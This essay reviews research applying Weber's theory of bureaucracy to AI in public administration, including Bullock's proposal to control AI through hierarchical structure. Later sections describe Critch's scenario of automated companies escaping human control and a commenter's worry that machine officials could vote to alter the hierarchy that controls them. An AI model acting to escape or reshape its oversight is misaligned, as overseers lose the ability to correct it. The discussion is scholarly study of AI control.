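# Bullock, Huang and Kim on Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy and Human Control

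## Weber's theory of bureaucracy and the research behind the article

"Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control" is a ten-page article by Justin Bullock, Hsini Huang and Kyoung-Cheol Kim, published in 2022 in the journal *Perspectives on Public Management and Governance*. It examines what happens when machine intelligence, the authors' term for AI systems able to make judgments or decisions that people would otherwise make, takes over the work of officials. The authors use Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy to analyze this change, and they treat human control of machines as an extension of the control and accountability that bureaucracies already apply to people.

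All three authors come from public administration, the academic study of how governments carry out their decisions. Bullock earned a doctorate at the University of Georgia in 2014 and became an assistant professor at Texas A&M University. The IBM Center for The Business of Government profiled him while he was there. Huang taught at National Taiwan University from 2014 to 2022 and is now an assistant professor at Leiden's Institute of Public Administration, according to Leiden University's staff profile, *Hsini Huang*. Kim was also a doctoral student at the University of Georgia, studying how AI changes organizations and the people in them.

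### What Weber meant by an ideal type

The German sociologist Weber (1864–1920) gave his main account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, which his widow, Marianne Weber, published after his death. He used the word for any organization, public or private, that runs on trained staff, fixed posts and written rules. His account is part of a larger theory of why people obey, which Sager and Rosser set out in *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021). People may obey because long custom supports the ruler (traditional authority), because they believe the ruler has exceptional gifts (charismatic authority), or because they accept that the orders are lawful and that the person giving them has the right to do so (legal authority). Weber considered bureaucracy the purest form of legal authority.

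Weber's model of bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture of a social form. The analyst exaggerates some features, leaves others out, and then compares the picture with a real case to see where they differ. "Ideal" does not mean desirable, and Weber wrote that such a construct "cannot be found empirically anywhere in reality". Sager and Rosser complain that later scholars kept mistaking the model for a description of real offices or for advice on how to run them. They would prefer that nobody use it as a guide to studying or designing present-day administration. That seems too strict for study, since Weber built ideal types to compare with real cases. Their objection is stronger against using the model for design, as Bullock later proposed. Bullock's ideal bureaucratic structure (IBS) uses Weber's model as a plan for controlling groups of intelligent agents, human or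 machine.

### Six features, and the hold each gives on the official

An official, in Weber's sense, is a trained person appointed to a post, which is a fixed set of tasks and powers that exists apart from whoever holds it. Weber credited organizations made of such posts with unmatched precision and speed, but their features also give someone a means of controlling the official.

Weber's *Bureaucracy* begins with fixed areas of competence. Rules assign each post its regular duties, define the commands its holder may give, and limit the means of coercion used to enforce them. In older empires, the ruler worked through table companions and court servants, who received their commissions case by case. Nobody had defined their powers precisely, so there was no clear limit that anyone could catch them exceeding.

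Posts also stand in a hierarchy, each supervised by a higher one and, in the fully developed form, with a single head at the top. This gives superiors control, and it gives the governed some control too, because citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to the office above it. Weber added that the higher office may not simply take over the lower one's business. It can correct the holder of a post, but when the post falls vacant, a new person fills it.

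In Weber's account, the office works from written documents and keeps the originals or drafts, so a supervisor or an appeal body can later reconstruct who decided what. Weber connected this to the separation of the office from the official's home, and of public money and equipment from private property. Officials use resources that belong to the organization and cannot treat the post as their own.

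Specialized training has mixed effects on control. An agency that recruits by examination knows roughly what its officials can do, and a trained colleague can recognize a bad decision. But training also gives officials knowledge that their masters lack, which Weber saw as a danger.

Full-time work is easier to connect with control. Administration was once a sideline, often for local notables, people of standing who served for honor rather than pay. Weber's *Bureaucracy* describes their work as slower and less uniform, partly because they depended less on their superiors. An official who works full time and lives on the salary has much less room to ignore instructions.

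The last feature is general rules that officials can learn. An agency with legal power to regulate a matter may do so only through general rules, not through a separate command for each person, which was how rulers had granted privileges and favors. Anyone who has learned the rules can check whether a decision follows from them.

Weber thought that order in an organization depends on its files and, more decisively, on discipline, by which he meant the officials' habit of painstaking obedience within their accustomed sphere. He thought the followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to hope that destroying public documents would destroy domination, because the habit of obedience would remain.

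### The official's position

Much of that habit comes from the official's terms of employment. A superior appoints the official. Weber held that an elected official is no longer purely bureaucratic, because someone who owes the post to voters or party bosses holds it independently of superiors. The official receives a fixed salary and a pension, both based on rank rather than the amount of work done. The official expects a career of moving from lower, worse-paid posts to higher ones, and in public service normally stays for life, but never owns the post. The shorter list of conditions that Sager and Rosser quote from Weber adds strict, uniform discipline and a permanent right to resign.

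The official accepts a duty of loyalty to the purpose of the post in return for a secure existence. Unlike a vassal's loyalty to a lord or a disciple's to a prophet, this loyalty is not to a person, so it continues when a minister leaves.

Weber argued that a monarch can replace inconvenient officials because other candidates are always waiting for promotion. Recruiting officials from families without property strengthens the ruler further, since only people with independent means can risk losing their posts. Weber's official is therefore controlled partly through training and conviction, and partly through what he hopes to gain and fears losing.

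### Weber's three warnings

Weber warned that an organization whose staff are loyal to posts rather than persons will work for "anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An occupying enemy need only replace the top officials. The rest carry on because everybody, including the enemy, needs the administration to keep running. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck spent years making his ministerial colleagues dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised to find that they went on administering as if he had been just another replaceable official.

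A bureaucracy is also among the hardest social structures to destroy. The individual official is a small cog who cannot start or stop the mechanism; normally only those at the very top can. The public cannot do without it either, because its work rests on expert training and a division of labor that nobody can improvise, and chaos follows if it stops. Weber concluded that revolutions, in the sense of wholly new forms of authority, were becoming increasingly impossible and were being replaced by coups d'état, in which new people seize the top and keep the apparatus.

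Weber also warns that a political master, whether an electorate, a parliament, a president or a king, is always in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and they resist a parliament's attempts to find things out for itself. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

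Weber's view that the apparatus works for anyone who reaches the top seems to conflict with his view that the person at the top is so helpless, but his examples suggest how both could be true. Officials will do their routine work for almost any master, but getting them to do something new, against their own judgment, takes knowledge that the master usually lacks. Weber also did not think the master's position was hopeless. Rulers had long used councils in which experts kept one another in check, and a constitutional king, who could draw on public criticism, controlled officials better than an absolute monarch who heard only from them. Weber also did not think that being indispensable was enough to give officials power, since slaves had been indispensable to some economies and did not rule.

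### Discretion and accountability

General rules leave some questions open, and discretion is an official's freedom to choose among the permitted decisions in a case. The word has other senses. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, compared its uses in law and other disciplines and found that the concept has many facets. Weber thought discretion was limited because every act of administration rests on a system of "rationally debatable 'reasons'", in which the official either applies a rule to the case or weighs ends against means. He added that the bureaucracy's own interest in power decides doubtful cases.

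Because the reasons are debatable, someone else can ask for them. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Human control is the ability of people in authority to direct, check, correct and stop what others do in the organization's name. An agency can have one without the other. For example, a manager may be able to switch off a system whose decisions nobody can explain. An official may also give a court a full account of a harm that no superior could have prevented.

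Weber had already described the idea of a judge without discretion, an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers the verdict and its reasons at the bottom. He remarked that his contemporaries angrily rejected this idea, perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic system of justice would come fairly close to it.

### From front-line officials to system designers

By the 1990s some Dutch agencies had come fairly close to it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two of them over several decades in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They started from political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 work on street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with citizens face to face. Lipsky had argued that these officials have so much discretion that their everyday decisions in effect become the policy.

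Dutch student grants once fitted that description well. Officials knew many applicants personally and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head refused a student seen arriving by car. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step forced the agency to standardize the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in great detail. After that, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person examined an application only if the student objected.

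Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could still weigh the circumstances. After that, a camera photographed the license plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed penalty. Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three types of agency by how far this kind of change had gone.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
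|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

Bovens and Zouridis's main finding was that discretion had moved to software designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who never saw an individual case. These people decided how to define vague legal terms, which data to use and which systems to link. In the student grant system, designers based the algorithm for travel expenses on a reading of the rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom such people answer. They proposed that parliament review the translation of law into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise circumstances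 the program had left out.

Weber might have welcomed part of this, since a program cannot be influenced by seeing who came by car. Bullock, Huang and Kim called the system-level agency the zenith of legal authority, but worried that its rigidity would make it unjust. They also cited Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that legal quality rose strongly where expert systems supported decisions fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, leaving a person in the process with little to do may be worse than either a real human decision or a fully automatic one.

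The argument covers only large agencies that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and it fits laws with an if/then form best. Within those limits it held up fairly well. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, reported that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. After years of additions to old software, even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules in either system. This damages accountability more directly than the shift of discretion does, because people cannot debate the reasons for a decision if nobody can find them.

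Zouridis and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar found that discretion was still there on the front line but hidden, and other work found that inspectors acted strategically to protect their room for judgment. Ministers and top managers also kept their formal authority, since they still had to approve each new application. They may not have understood what they were approving, which would be Weber's dilettante problem again, with software engineers as the experts.

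### Bullock's route to the "artificial bureaucrat"

These Dutch systems calculated results from rules that people had written. AI raised the further possibility that software might make the judgment itself. *Reforming Administration*, Bullock's 2018 conference paper on replacing human decisions with AI, started from the work of Bovens and Zouridis. Bullock developed the idea in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, which Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique* summarizes for French-speaking administrators.

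The 2019 article sorts an agency's tasks by complexity, roughly how many considerations bear on a case, and by uncertainty, roughly how much about the case or the right answer is unknown. Tasks low in both suit AI best, while tasks high in both still call for human discretion. In the Dutch cases, a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit is low in both, unlike deciding whether a student's parents are truly unwilling to pay or merely say so. Sorting by task has an advantage over asking whether AI can replace "the official", since most posts contain tasks of both kinds. But which tasks suit AI changes as machines improve.

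*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, a related paper by Young, Bullock and Lecy, introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the discretion that AI systems exercise for an agency. It also offered managers a framework for deciding whether and how to use artificial discretion. In a later related paper, from 2020, Bullock, Matthew Young and Yi-Fan Wang asked how AI and the form of a bureaucracy change each other.

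In the same year Bullock and Kim published *Creation of Artificial Bureaucrats*. Bukhtoyarov and Bukhtoyarova, in *Fill In, Accept, Submit, and Prove that You Are not a Robot*, apply the paper's term to the algorithm that checks a citizen's claim and grants or dismisses it, often the only "bureaucrat" the citizen meets. They quote Bullock and Kim's expectation of a time when "both human and artificial bureaucrats exist and play important roles". An organization where people and AI systems both fill posts or perform their tasks is a hybrid bureaucracy. Calling the machine a bureaucrat is a bolder claim than calling it a tool. The official who uses a tool is responsible for it, but a bureaucrat occupies a post, and in Weber's model every post has a limited area of authority, a superior and written records.

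## The 2022 article: AI systems in the posts of human officials

Bullock, Huang and Kim take the idea of an artificial bureaucrat literally. Weber assumed that the holder of a post would be a person. They drop that assumption and consider how well people and machines can each fill the official's role, and what then happens to the posts and the organization that contains them.

### Why a machine in a post needs a superior

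Kim, the article's corresponding author, restated much of its reasoning in a doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government* (2024). In Kim's account, no one person can gather and process all the information an agency needs, so the agency divides the work into specialized jobs. Someone then has to fit the pieces together, so authority passes down a hierarchy, and managers coordinate the people below them and the departments beside them. Kim draws on Weber and on Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organizations and a founder of AI research. Simon thought that any complex system made of limited parts needs a hierarchy, and his examples included governments, the human body and books.

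Citing the 2022 article, Kim writes that even advanced AI cannot keep up with everything in a complex and changing environment. It has to cooperate with other decision-makers, and it may need systematic control.

The need for control comes from discretion. Kim and Bullock measure discretion as the gap between what a controller expects of a subordinate and what the subordinate actually does. This is broader than the freedom to choose among permitted decisions, since it also includes mistakes and disobedience. To close the gap completely, the controller would have to know and process everything the subordinate does, which would leave little reason to have a subordinate. By this measure, a machine has discretion as soon as an agency lets it decide, because it can follow its program step by step and still act in ways that the people who installed it didn't expect.

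Bureaucracies have long used rules, supervision and records to narrow this gap in people. Bullock, Huang and Kim therefore treat human control of AI as an extension of that work to a new kind of subordinate.

The argument depends on machines staying limited. If one system could do all of an agency's work well, the agency would have less reason to divide that work among specialized posts. But a minister still could not follow every decision the system made, and would need other people or machines to watch parts of it and report back. Some hierarchy would therefore survive for control, even if the work no longer required it.

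Once machines fill some posts, the work of the remaining officials changes. Kim expects people and AI systems to divide tasks according to what each does better, but the division may be less clear in practice. Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, whom Kim cites, describe how a machine's output can become a rule, sometimes unspoken, for the person who acts on it. An official who receives a recommended decision on every case may still have the power to decide but rarely use it.

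Managers have to coordinate these two kinds of worker, and Kim repeatedly cites the 2022 article on the importance of that role. But Kim also notes the growing interest in algorithmic management, in which AI does the manager's job. If machines replace people at both levels, the chain of human superiors the argument relies on gets shorter.

When an AI system takes over an official's task, the people who use it answer for the results, because AI currently bears no institutional responsibility. Kim describes this as a "disentanglement" of performing a task from taking responsibility for it; in Weber's bureaucracy, the same official did both. Kim gives the example of American police who relied on an AI system and arrested the wrong people. The US government has begun appointing chief AI officers, which places responsibility higher in the hierarchy, but a senior title does not by itself give them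 a better understanding of what the system is doing.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) presents AI as part of the bureaucracy's structure, neither a mere tool nor a being with moral status. That would put it closer to the rules and files than to the staff, which is the main reason to hesitate over calling it an official. Well-designed AI would then support the moral judgment of individual officials, and everyone who exercises that judgment would remain answerable to elected politicians. This view makes it harder for anyone to blame the machine, since people don't hold rules or files responsible for mistakes. Treating the machine as an official is still useful because it reminds an agency to limit the machine's authority and give it a superior.

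### Six challenges for public organizations

The three authors worked out the consequences more fully with Matthew Young in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Bullock, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations*, use both Weber and Simon to identify six challenges:

- a smaller range of tasks for human officials
- a loss of control by human managers
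- a changing bureaucratic structure
- a change in the bounded rationality of those who decide
- the value alignment of public organizations
- a new balance between formal and informal communication

The shrinking range of tasks affects control as well as jobs. Officials learn to recognize a strange case by deciding hundreds of ordinary ones. If machines take over the ordinary cases, the agency may eventually have nobody qualified to check the machines. The change in structure has already occurred in the Dutch agencies.

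Bounded rationality is Simon's term for how people with limited information, time and attention settle for a decision that is good enough. AI loosens some of these limits. A system can compare a claim with every earlier claim, which no official has time to do. But the official must then also evaluate the system's recommendation, and may be unable to find out how the system reached it, so it is not obvious that the official's final judgment improves.

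"Value alignment" here concerns the whole organization, including its machines. Simon separated questions of fact from questions of value, which helps show where an agency might go wrong. Whether a claimant earns less than the legal limit is a question of fact, while how many eligible people the agency may wrongly refuse in order to prevent one wrong payment is a question of value. If designers tune a system to make as few errors as possible, they have answered the second question by counting both kinds of error equally, perhaps without noticing.

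Communication is a challenge because officials share much of what they know in conversation. For example, one official might warn another that people keep misreading question 12 on a form. A machine that receives only the completed forms won't get this warning unless someone realizes that it needs to be turned into a formal instruction and writes one.

Bullock and colleagues connect all six to two larger dangers, dehumanization and the loss of human control. They think agencies can preserve human dignity and control by understanding how specialization, hierarchy, facts, human judgment and bounded rationality affect one another. This remedy is rather general. Huang and Chen (2023), in *Public Administration Research on Human and AI Collaboration*, returned to the effects on roles, control and communication, and combined Weber with organizational humanism, an approach that gives weight to the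 needs of the people who work in an organization. That addition makes sense because Weber's model can be used to show that an agency has kept control of its decisions, but not whether people would want to work there.

### An illustration: 2,000 benefit claims a day

An invented example illustrates the loss of managerial control. Ten officials in a benefits office each decide 20 claims a day, and a supervisor rechecks 20 of the 200, or 10%. The agency then replaces the officials with a machine that decides 2,000 claims a day. The supervisor still has time for only 20 checks, which now cover 1% of the claims. To recheck 10% again, the agency would need 200 checks a day and ten supervisors, as many people as the machine replaced.

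That comparison makes control look more expensive than it is. At the old rates, 2,000 claims would have taken 100 officials and ten supervisors. The agency can keep the old level of checking and still save the work of 100 people, so control suffers only if the agency tries to save on supervisors too.

The fall from 10% to 1% is also a poor measure of what the agency has lost. If a fault causes one bad decision in every 200 claims, the ten officials make one bad decision a day, and the supervisor has a 10% chance of checking it. The machine makes ten a day, and 20 random checks have almost the same chance, about 9.6%, of including at least one of them. The supervisor therefore still finds the problem after about ten working days on average, but by then it has affected about 100 claimants instead of ten. Ten supervisors would have a 65% chance of finding it on any given day, and would usually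 do so before it had affected more than 20 people.

A machine's fault is at least easy to repair once someone finds it, because one correction applies to every later claim, whereas ten officials may each make different mistakes. All these figures depend on supervisors recognizing a bad decision when they see one. If supervisors have got used to trusting the machine, ten of them may catch few more bad decisions than one would.

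Checking is only one of the ways in which Weber's bureaucracy controls an official. The others do not all carry over to the machine.

| Weber's feature | How it controls the ten officials | Does it control the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed area of authority | Rules limit what each may decide | Yes, if access permissions block everything else |
| Hierarchy | The supervisor corrects them, and claimants can appeal | Yes, if enough people check decisions and hear appeals |
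| Written records | The file shows who decided and why | Partly; a complete log may still lack reasons |
| Specialized training | Examinations show what they can do | Partly; tests before use cover only some kinds of claim |
| General rules | Anyone who knows the rules can check a decision | Partly; a system that learned from examples may follow no written rule |
| Full-time work | They depend on the post for a living | No |
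| Salary, pension and career | They hope for promotion and fear dismissal | No |
| Duty to the post | They feel bound to its purpose | No |

Kim explains the bottom three rows with an idea from the management theorist Chester Barnard, who held that authority works only when subordinates accept it. Employees obey within a certain range, which Barnard called the zone of indifference, as long as what they receive from the organization seems a fair return for what it asks of them. A machine receives nothing, so it has no such bargain. In an online comment to Bullock, Kim also wrote that authority is a cognitive phenomenon for humans and differs from the way machines handle information.

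The absence of a bargain has some advantages. The machine has no relatives to favor and no career to protect by hiding mistakes. Weber wanted officials to decide impersonally, though Kim, again citing the 2022 article, notes that Weber knew people could never fully do so. But an official with a conscience and a professional reputation is also an obstacle to a bad instruction. If a minister orders the office to reject every claim from one district, some of the ten officials may object, delay or talk to a journalist. A machine carries out the order at once, unless its designers have built in a safeguard against such orders.

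Kim revisits a dispute from the 1930s and 1940s that bears on this. The political scientist Herman Finer argued that legal and political institutions must control officials from outside and keep their discretion small. Carl Friedrich replied that no law can foresee every case, so good administration also depends on officials' own sense of responsibility. Finer's kind of control can be applied to the claims machine, at least in principle. Friedrich's would work only if designers could build in a substitute for professional responsibility, and a benefits agency would then have to test whether the substitute held up in cases nobody had foreseen.

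Pay, promotion and duty still influence the people around the machine. An agency can reward a designer who reports a fault and discipline a supervisor who approves decisions without reading them. This gives the agency some indirect control, but it can also make accountability unfair. A supervisor who answers for 2,000 decisions a day and sees 20 of them will take the blame for many errors that diligence could not have prevented.

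A machine has no tenure, so the agency can switch it off without a hearing, and this form of control looks stronger than before. But if the ten officials have left and nobody has trained successors, switching it off will leave 2,000 people a day without a decision. The public's dependence on bureaucracy, which Weber had warned about, would make the machine very hard to switch off.

Bullock and colleagues admit in the Oxford chapter that Weber's and Simon's theories may become less relevant in hybrid bureaucracies. This is somewhat at odds with Kim's dissertation, which cites the 2022 article for the view that the classic studies still offer relevant insights. The illustration suggests that both are partly right. What Weber wrote about limited authority, supervision and records still applies when a machine does the work, but his and Barnard's accounts of why officials obey do not. Kim also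 accepts that theories of administration may need to change because they assume that only humans make autonomous decisions.

### Whether AI strengthens bureaucracy or escapes control

In *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation*, Newman, Mintrom and O'Neill (2022) also use Weber but reach different conclusions. They point to data from many countries showing that bureaucratic public organizations are not disappearing, although critics have long called them inflexible and wasteful and some observers expected digital technology to put an end to them. They explain this through Weber's image of public administration as a machine, arguing that AI reinforces existing bureaucratic tendencies and can strengthen bureaucracy's core purpose.

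*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) similarly treats AI as a form of what Weber called rationalization, which in the state meant building a machine-like apparatus of rules. This approach usefully avoids arguments about machine consciousness and looks only at what the systems observably do. The paper also cites Muellerleile and Robertson, who found strong traces of Weber's bureaucratic logic in the use of AI and data, and no radical break with the past.

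This reading is right about the procedures in the benefits office, where the machine applies the same process to every claim, keeps a fuller log than any clerk and never decides a case as a favor. It is less convincing about the staff, because the ten trained officials, whose career and sense of duty were a large part of Weber's account, are gone. An agency can survive, and look more bureaucratic from outside, after losing most of the people who made it a bureaucracy. Evidence that bureaucratic organizations persist cannot distinguish this loss from a real strengthening of bureaucracy. Newman, Mintrom and O'Neill also published in February 2022, before the generative systems that followed had reached most public agencies, so their data provide little evidence about machines that take over an official's judgment.

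Their argument is nonetheless compatible with that of Bullock, Huang and Kim. If AI makes an organization more bureaucratic, bureaucratic means of control should still apply to it. Heidelberg (2024), in *What's old is new*, accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. Heidelberg regards AI as functionally similar to bureaucracy and to operations research, the use of mathematics to plan and manage large undertakings. Heidelberg argues that AI perfects bureaucracy rather than freeing society from it, deepens the commitment to it and dehumanizes people further. Heidelberg is therefore very skeptical that regulation can bring AI under meaningful human control, because AI itself perfects the idea of regulating social life.

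This point bears on the central argument of the 2022 article, because it makes the proposed remedy part of the problem. It seems too strong as a claim about all control, though. Bureaucracies regularly regulate other bureaucracies, through courts and audit offices for example, and sometimes succeed. In the illustration, a supervisor who finds the fault after ten days and has it corrected has exercised limited but real control over the machine.

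Heidelberg's argument is stronger on what happens as the amount of checking grows. An agency that finds ten supervisors too expensive will be tempted to buy a second machine to check the first. Someone must then check the second machine, so the supervisor again reviews only a small sample, this time of the second machine's verdicts. Each step is a sensible bureaucratic response to the one before, but it leaves people less directly involved in judging the claims.

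Heidelberg also thinks it is a mistake to put hope in democratization, because mass democracy already depends on bureaucracy. It does, but this does not show that voters are powerless. A parliament can require the benefits agency to employ ten supervisors, or to let every rejected claimant speak to a person. However, it cannot easily run the benefits system without the agency, which weakens any threat to close the agency down.

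Claimants could still be at risk even if the people at the top controlled the machines effectively. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider the possible effects of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's). They warn that it could give governments so much power of surveillance and control that they become despotic, or strengthen private actors so much that the state loses its legitimacy. They expect these changes to come partly through the automation of discretion. In the first case, the machines might obey their superiors perfectly, and the claimants' protection would then depend on whether courts, parliaments and the press could still control those superiors.

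## Bullock's proposal to control AI through bureaucratic structure

The article considers what happens when an agency puts machines into the posts of officials. Bullock had gone further in May 2021, about a year before the article appeared. In an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, he suggested doing this on purpose, because a bureaucracy might keep the machines under control. He claimed that the ideal bureaucratic structure (IBS), Weber's model used as a design, has "an unparalleled ability to control and direct" groups of intelligent agents toward common goals.

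### From a description to a design

In the essay, Bullock applied Weber's theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. He mainly considered a world with many people and many AI systems, where giving one machine the right orders would not solve the problem.

The structure determines how information moves, who makes which decisions, and what actions may follow. Machine officials, which Bullock called "machine beamte" after Weber's German word for officials, then fill the posts. In the benefits office, for example, one system might check incomes and another might check disability claims, but neither could issue a payment. The whole hierarchy would be under democratic control.

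In the discussion below the essay, Bullock listed the means of controlling a machine official: training and certification, incentives to act on that training, and a higher authority that decides whether to give it more influence. He admitted that none of this was new. Training and promotion carry over to machines fairly well, since an agency can test a system and widen its permissions as it proves reliable. Incentives are harder to apply, because a machine has no salary or career to lose. The rewards developers use to train AI systems before deployment are closer to an official's education than to a salary.

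Bullock quoted the idea of a machine official from a manuscript that he and a co-author had under review, without naming the co-author or the journal. A month later, *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach* (Kim, 2021) listed a manuscript by Kim and Bullock with the same title as the 2022 article, then in the final round at the journal that published it. This may well be the manuscript Bullock quoted, but neither Kim nor Bullock said so.

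Bullock assumed that AI would develop gradually, as in Eric Drexler's picture of the future, where many narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, work together and become more capable over time. A hierarchy needs gradual development because superiors have to see how a system performs before they can correct it or trust it with more. Narrow systems also depend on one another, as Weber's specialists do.

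### A process that does not depend on who fills the posts

Bullock combined Weber's theory with the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which Critch had published two months earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Such a process tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can end up in front and lead the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explained in a forum comment (as tkgilbert) that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, account for these processes better than the particular agents do.

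Critch was mainly worried about harmful processes of this kind. In one of his stories, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending stayed the same because competition kept rewarding whoever automated faster, so shutting down or aligning one company would not have prevented it.

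Bullock saw that a bureaucracy has the same two properties. Its work continues when officials are replaced, and superiors correct officials who deviate. Critch had written that safe processes were also possible and that creating them required mechanism design, which means choosing rules for how agents interact so that their own choices lead to a good result. Bullock proposed the IBS as such a design.

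This makes good use of Weber, but robustness is only welcome while the process is going the right way. A structure that corrects a machine when it deviates may also block a reformer, which was part of Weber's worry about how hard a bureaucracy is to destroy. Replacing an official also works differently with machines, because the new machine may be a copy of the old one with the same fault.

Critch's stories raise a further difficulty. Even if each company had had a flawless internal hierarchy, competition between them could still have led to the same disaster. Bureaucratic structure would help only if some authority had power over all the companies, and that would bring the world closer to having a single bureaucracy.

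### Whose goals the structure serves

Weber warned that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. This reminded Bullock of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. In both cases, skill at reaching goals is no evidence that the goals are good. One reader extended the point to technology in general, arguing that more capability in one part of society does not necessarily benefit the whole, and Bullock agreed.

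The two ideas still describe different dangers. Weber feared that the wrong people would take over an obedient bureaucracy. People who invoke the orthogonality thesis usually fear that a machine will have goals nobody gave it. Bullock's hierarchy is meant to restrain machines that develop such goals. Its only safeguard against the wrong people at the top is the requirement of democratic control.

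Another reader pointed out that bureaucracy addresses how an organization spreads, monitors and enforces its rules, but not which rules are right, which the reader thought more important. Bullock accepted this and said he had no good technical answer. He mentioned a scheme from *The End of Man?*, a book by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, in which all citizens rank proposals on a device like a smartphone. Citizens could use the scheme to decide whether to raise a benefit, but it would help less with choices hidden inside a system, such as how many eligible claimants the system may wrongly refuse.

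### Robert Moses and the gaming of targets

One commenter doubted that bureaucracies control even people well enough to serve as a model for controlling AI. Once an organization rewards a measure, its members learn to raise the measure without serving the purpose behind it. Managers work for their own promotion, or make their department look good even when this harms the organization. The commenter granted that bureaucracies achieve some alignment, for example by giving ambitious people a career to pursue so that they don't try to take over the country. But bureaucracy failed to control Robert Moses, who amassed great power as an unelected New York official, and a control system for powerful AI should at least have worked on him.

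Moses shaped the roads, bridges and parks of New York for more than 40 years without ever winning an election, and at times he held 12 posts at once. He was an expert at drafting laws and helped create the state park bodies he later ran. His bridge authority kept its tolls and used them to finance new projects instead of paying off its debts. The wording of its bond contracts and its commissioners' long terms protected the authority from mayors and governors.

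Bullock agreed that no bureaucracy has fully solved the problem of gaming, but replied that many bureaucratic failures come from limits on information and communication, which narrow AI systems could greatly reduce under the right circumstances. Better information might have helped early in the Moses case, since politicians with a better grasp of his drafts might have refused to pass them. It wouldn't have been enough later, when mayors and governors could see what Moses was doing but had little power to stop him.

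A defender of the IBS could answer that Moses no longer fit Weber's model. He held a dozen posts instead of one, and had money that his superiors did not control. A designer could forbid both. It would be harder to stop a machine official from influencing the rules for its own post, because the people approving those rules might have to rely on the machine to explain them.

### Whether machines would cure rigidity

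Another commenter argued that bureaucracies become rigid with age, because organizations add rules more readily than they repeal them. Eventually no official can change anything, even one who knows what needs changing. New companies replace old ones in business, and voters in a democracy can remove a government without destroying the country. The commenter feared a single bureaucracy of AI systems that nobody could ever overthrow. It might leave people much better off than they are today, but stuck at whatever stage it had reached when it became rigid.

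Bullock answered that Weber required rules that officials can learn, but that these rules can change, and a machine could learn new ones quickly. He attributed rigidity to human officials' limited ability to handle and share information, and suggested that AI systems could adjust the structure by weighted voting. The commenter replied that if such voting worked, human organizations should be able to use it too. The voting would also let the machines alter the hierarchy meant to control them.

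Bullock later gave almost the opposite answer to a reader who wanted more room for bottom-up ideas, saying that people might want to keep machine officials rigid and give up some adaptability for control. The two answers are compatible if people can change the rules quickly and machines cannot change them at all. But the pace of change would then depend on people again, and Bullock had blamed bureaucratic rigidity on human limits.

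To find out whether human limits really are the cause, the commenter suggested asking how fast the work of revising the rules grows as rules accumulate. Suppose an organization has 100 rules and wants to change some of them without unexpected side effects. If rules never affect one another, it can check each one separately. If any two might conflict, it has to check all 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If any group of rules might interact in its own way, it has to check every combination, or about 10^30 (2^100). The times below assume that a person needs five minutes for each check and a machine makes a billion checks a second.

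| Scope of the check | Number of checks | One person | One machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule | 100 | About 8 hours | Far less than a second |
| Every pair | 4,950 | About 10 working weeks | Far less than a second |
| Every combination | About 10^30 | Impossible | About 40 trillion years |

If conflicts arise only between pairs of rules, Bullock's reply is good, because a machine can do almost instantly what would take a person ten weeks. But if every combination of rules matters, faster machines hardly help, because each new rule doubles the number of combinations. A machine a thousand times faster could deal with only about ten more rules in the same time.

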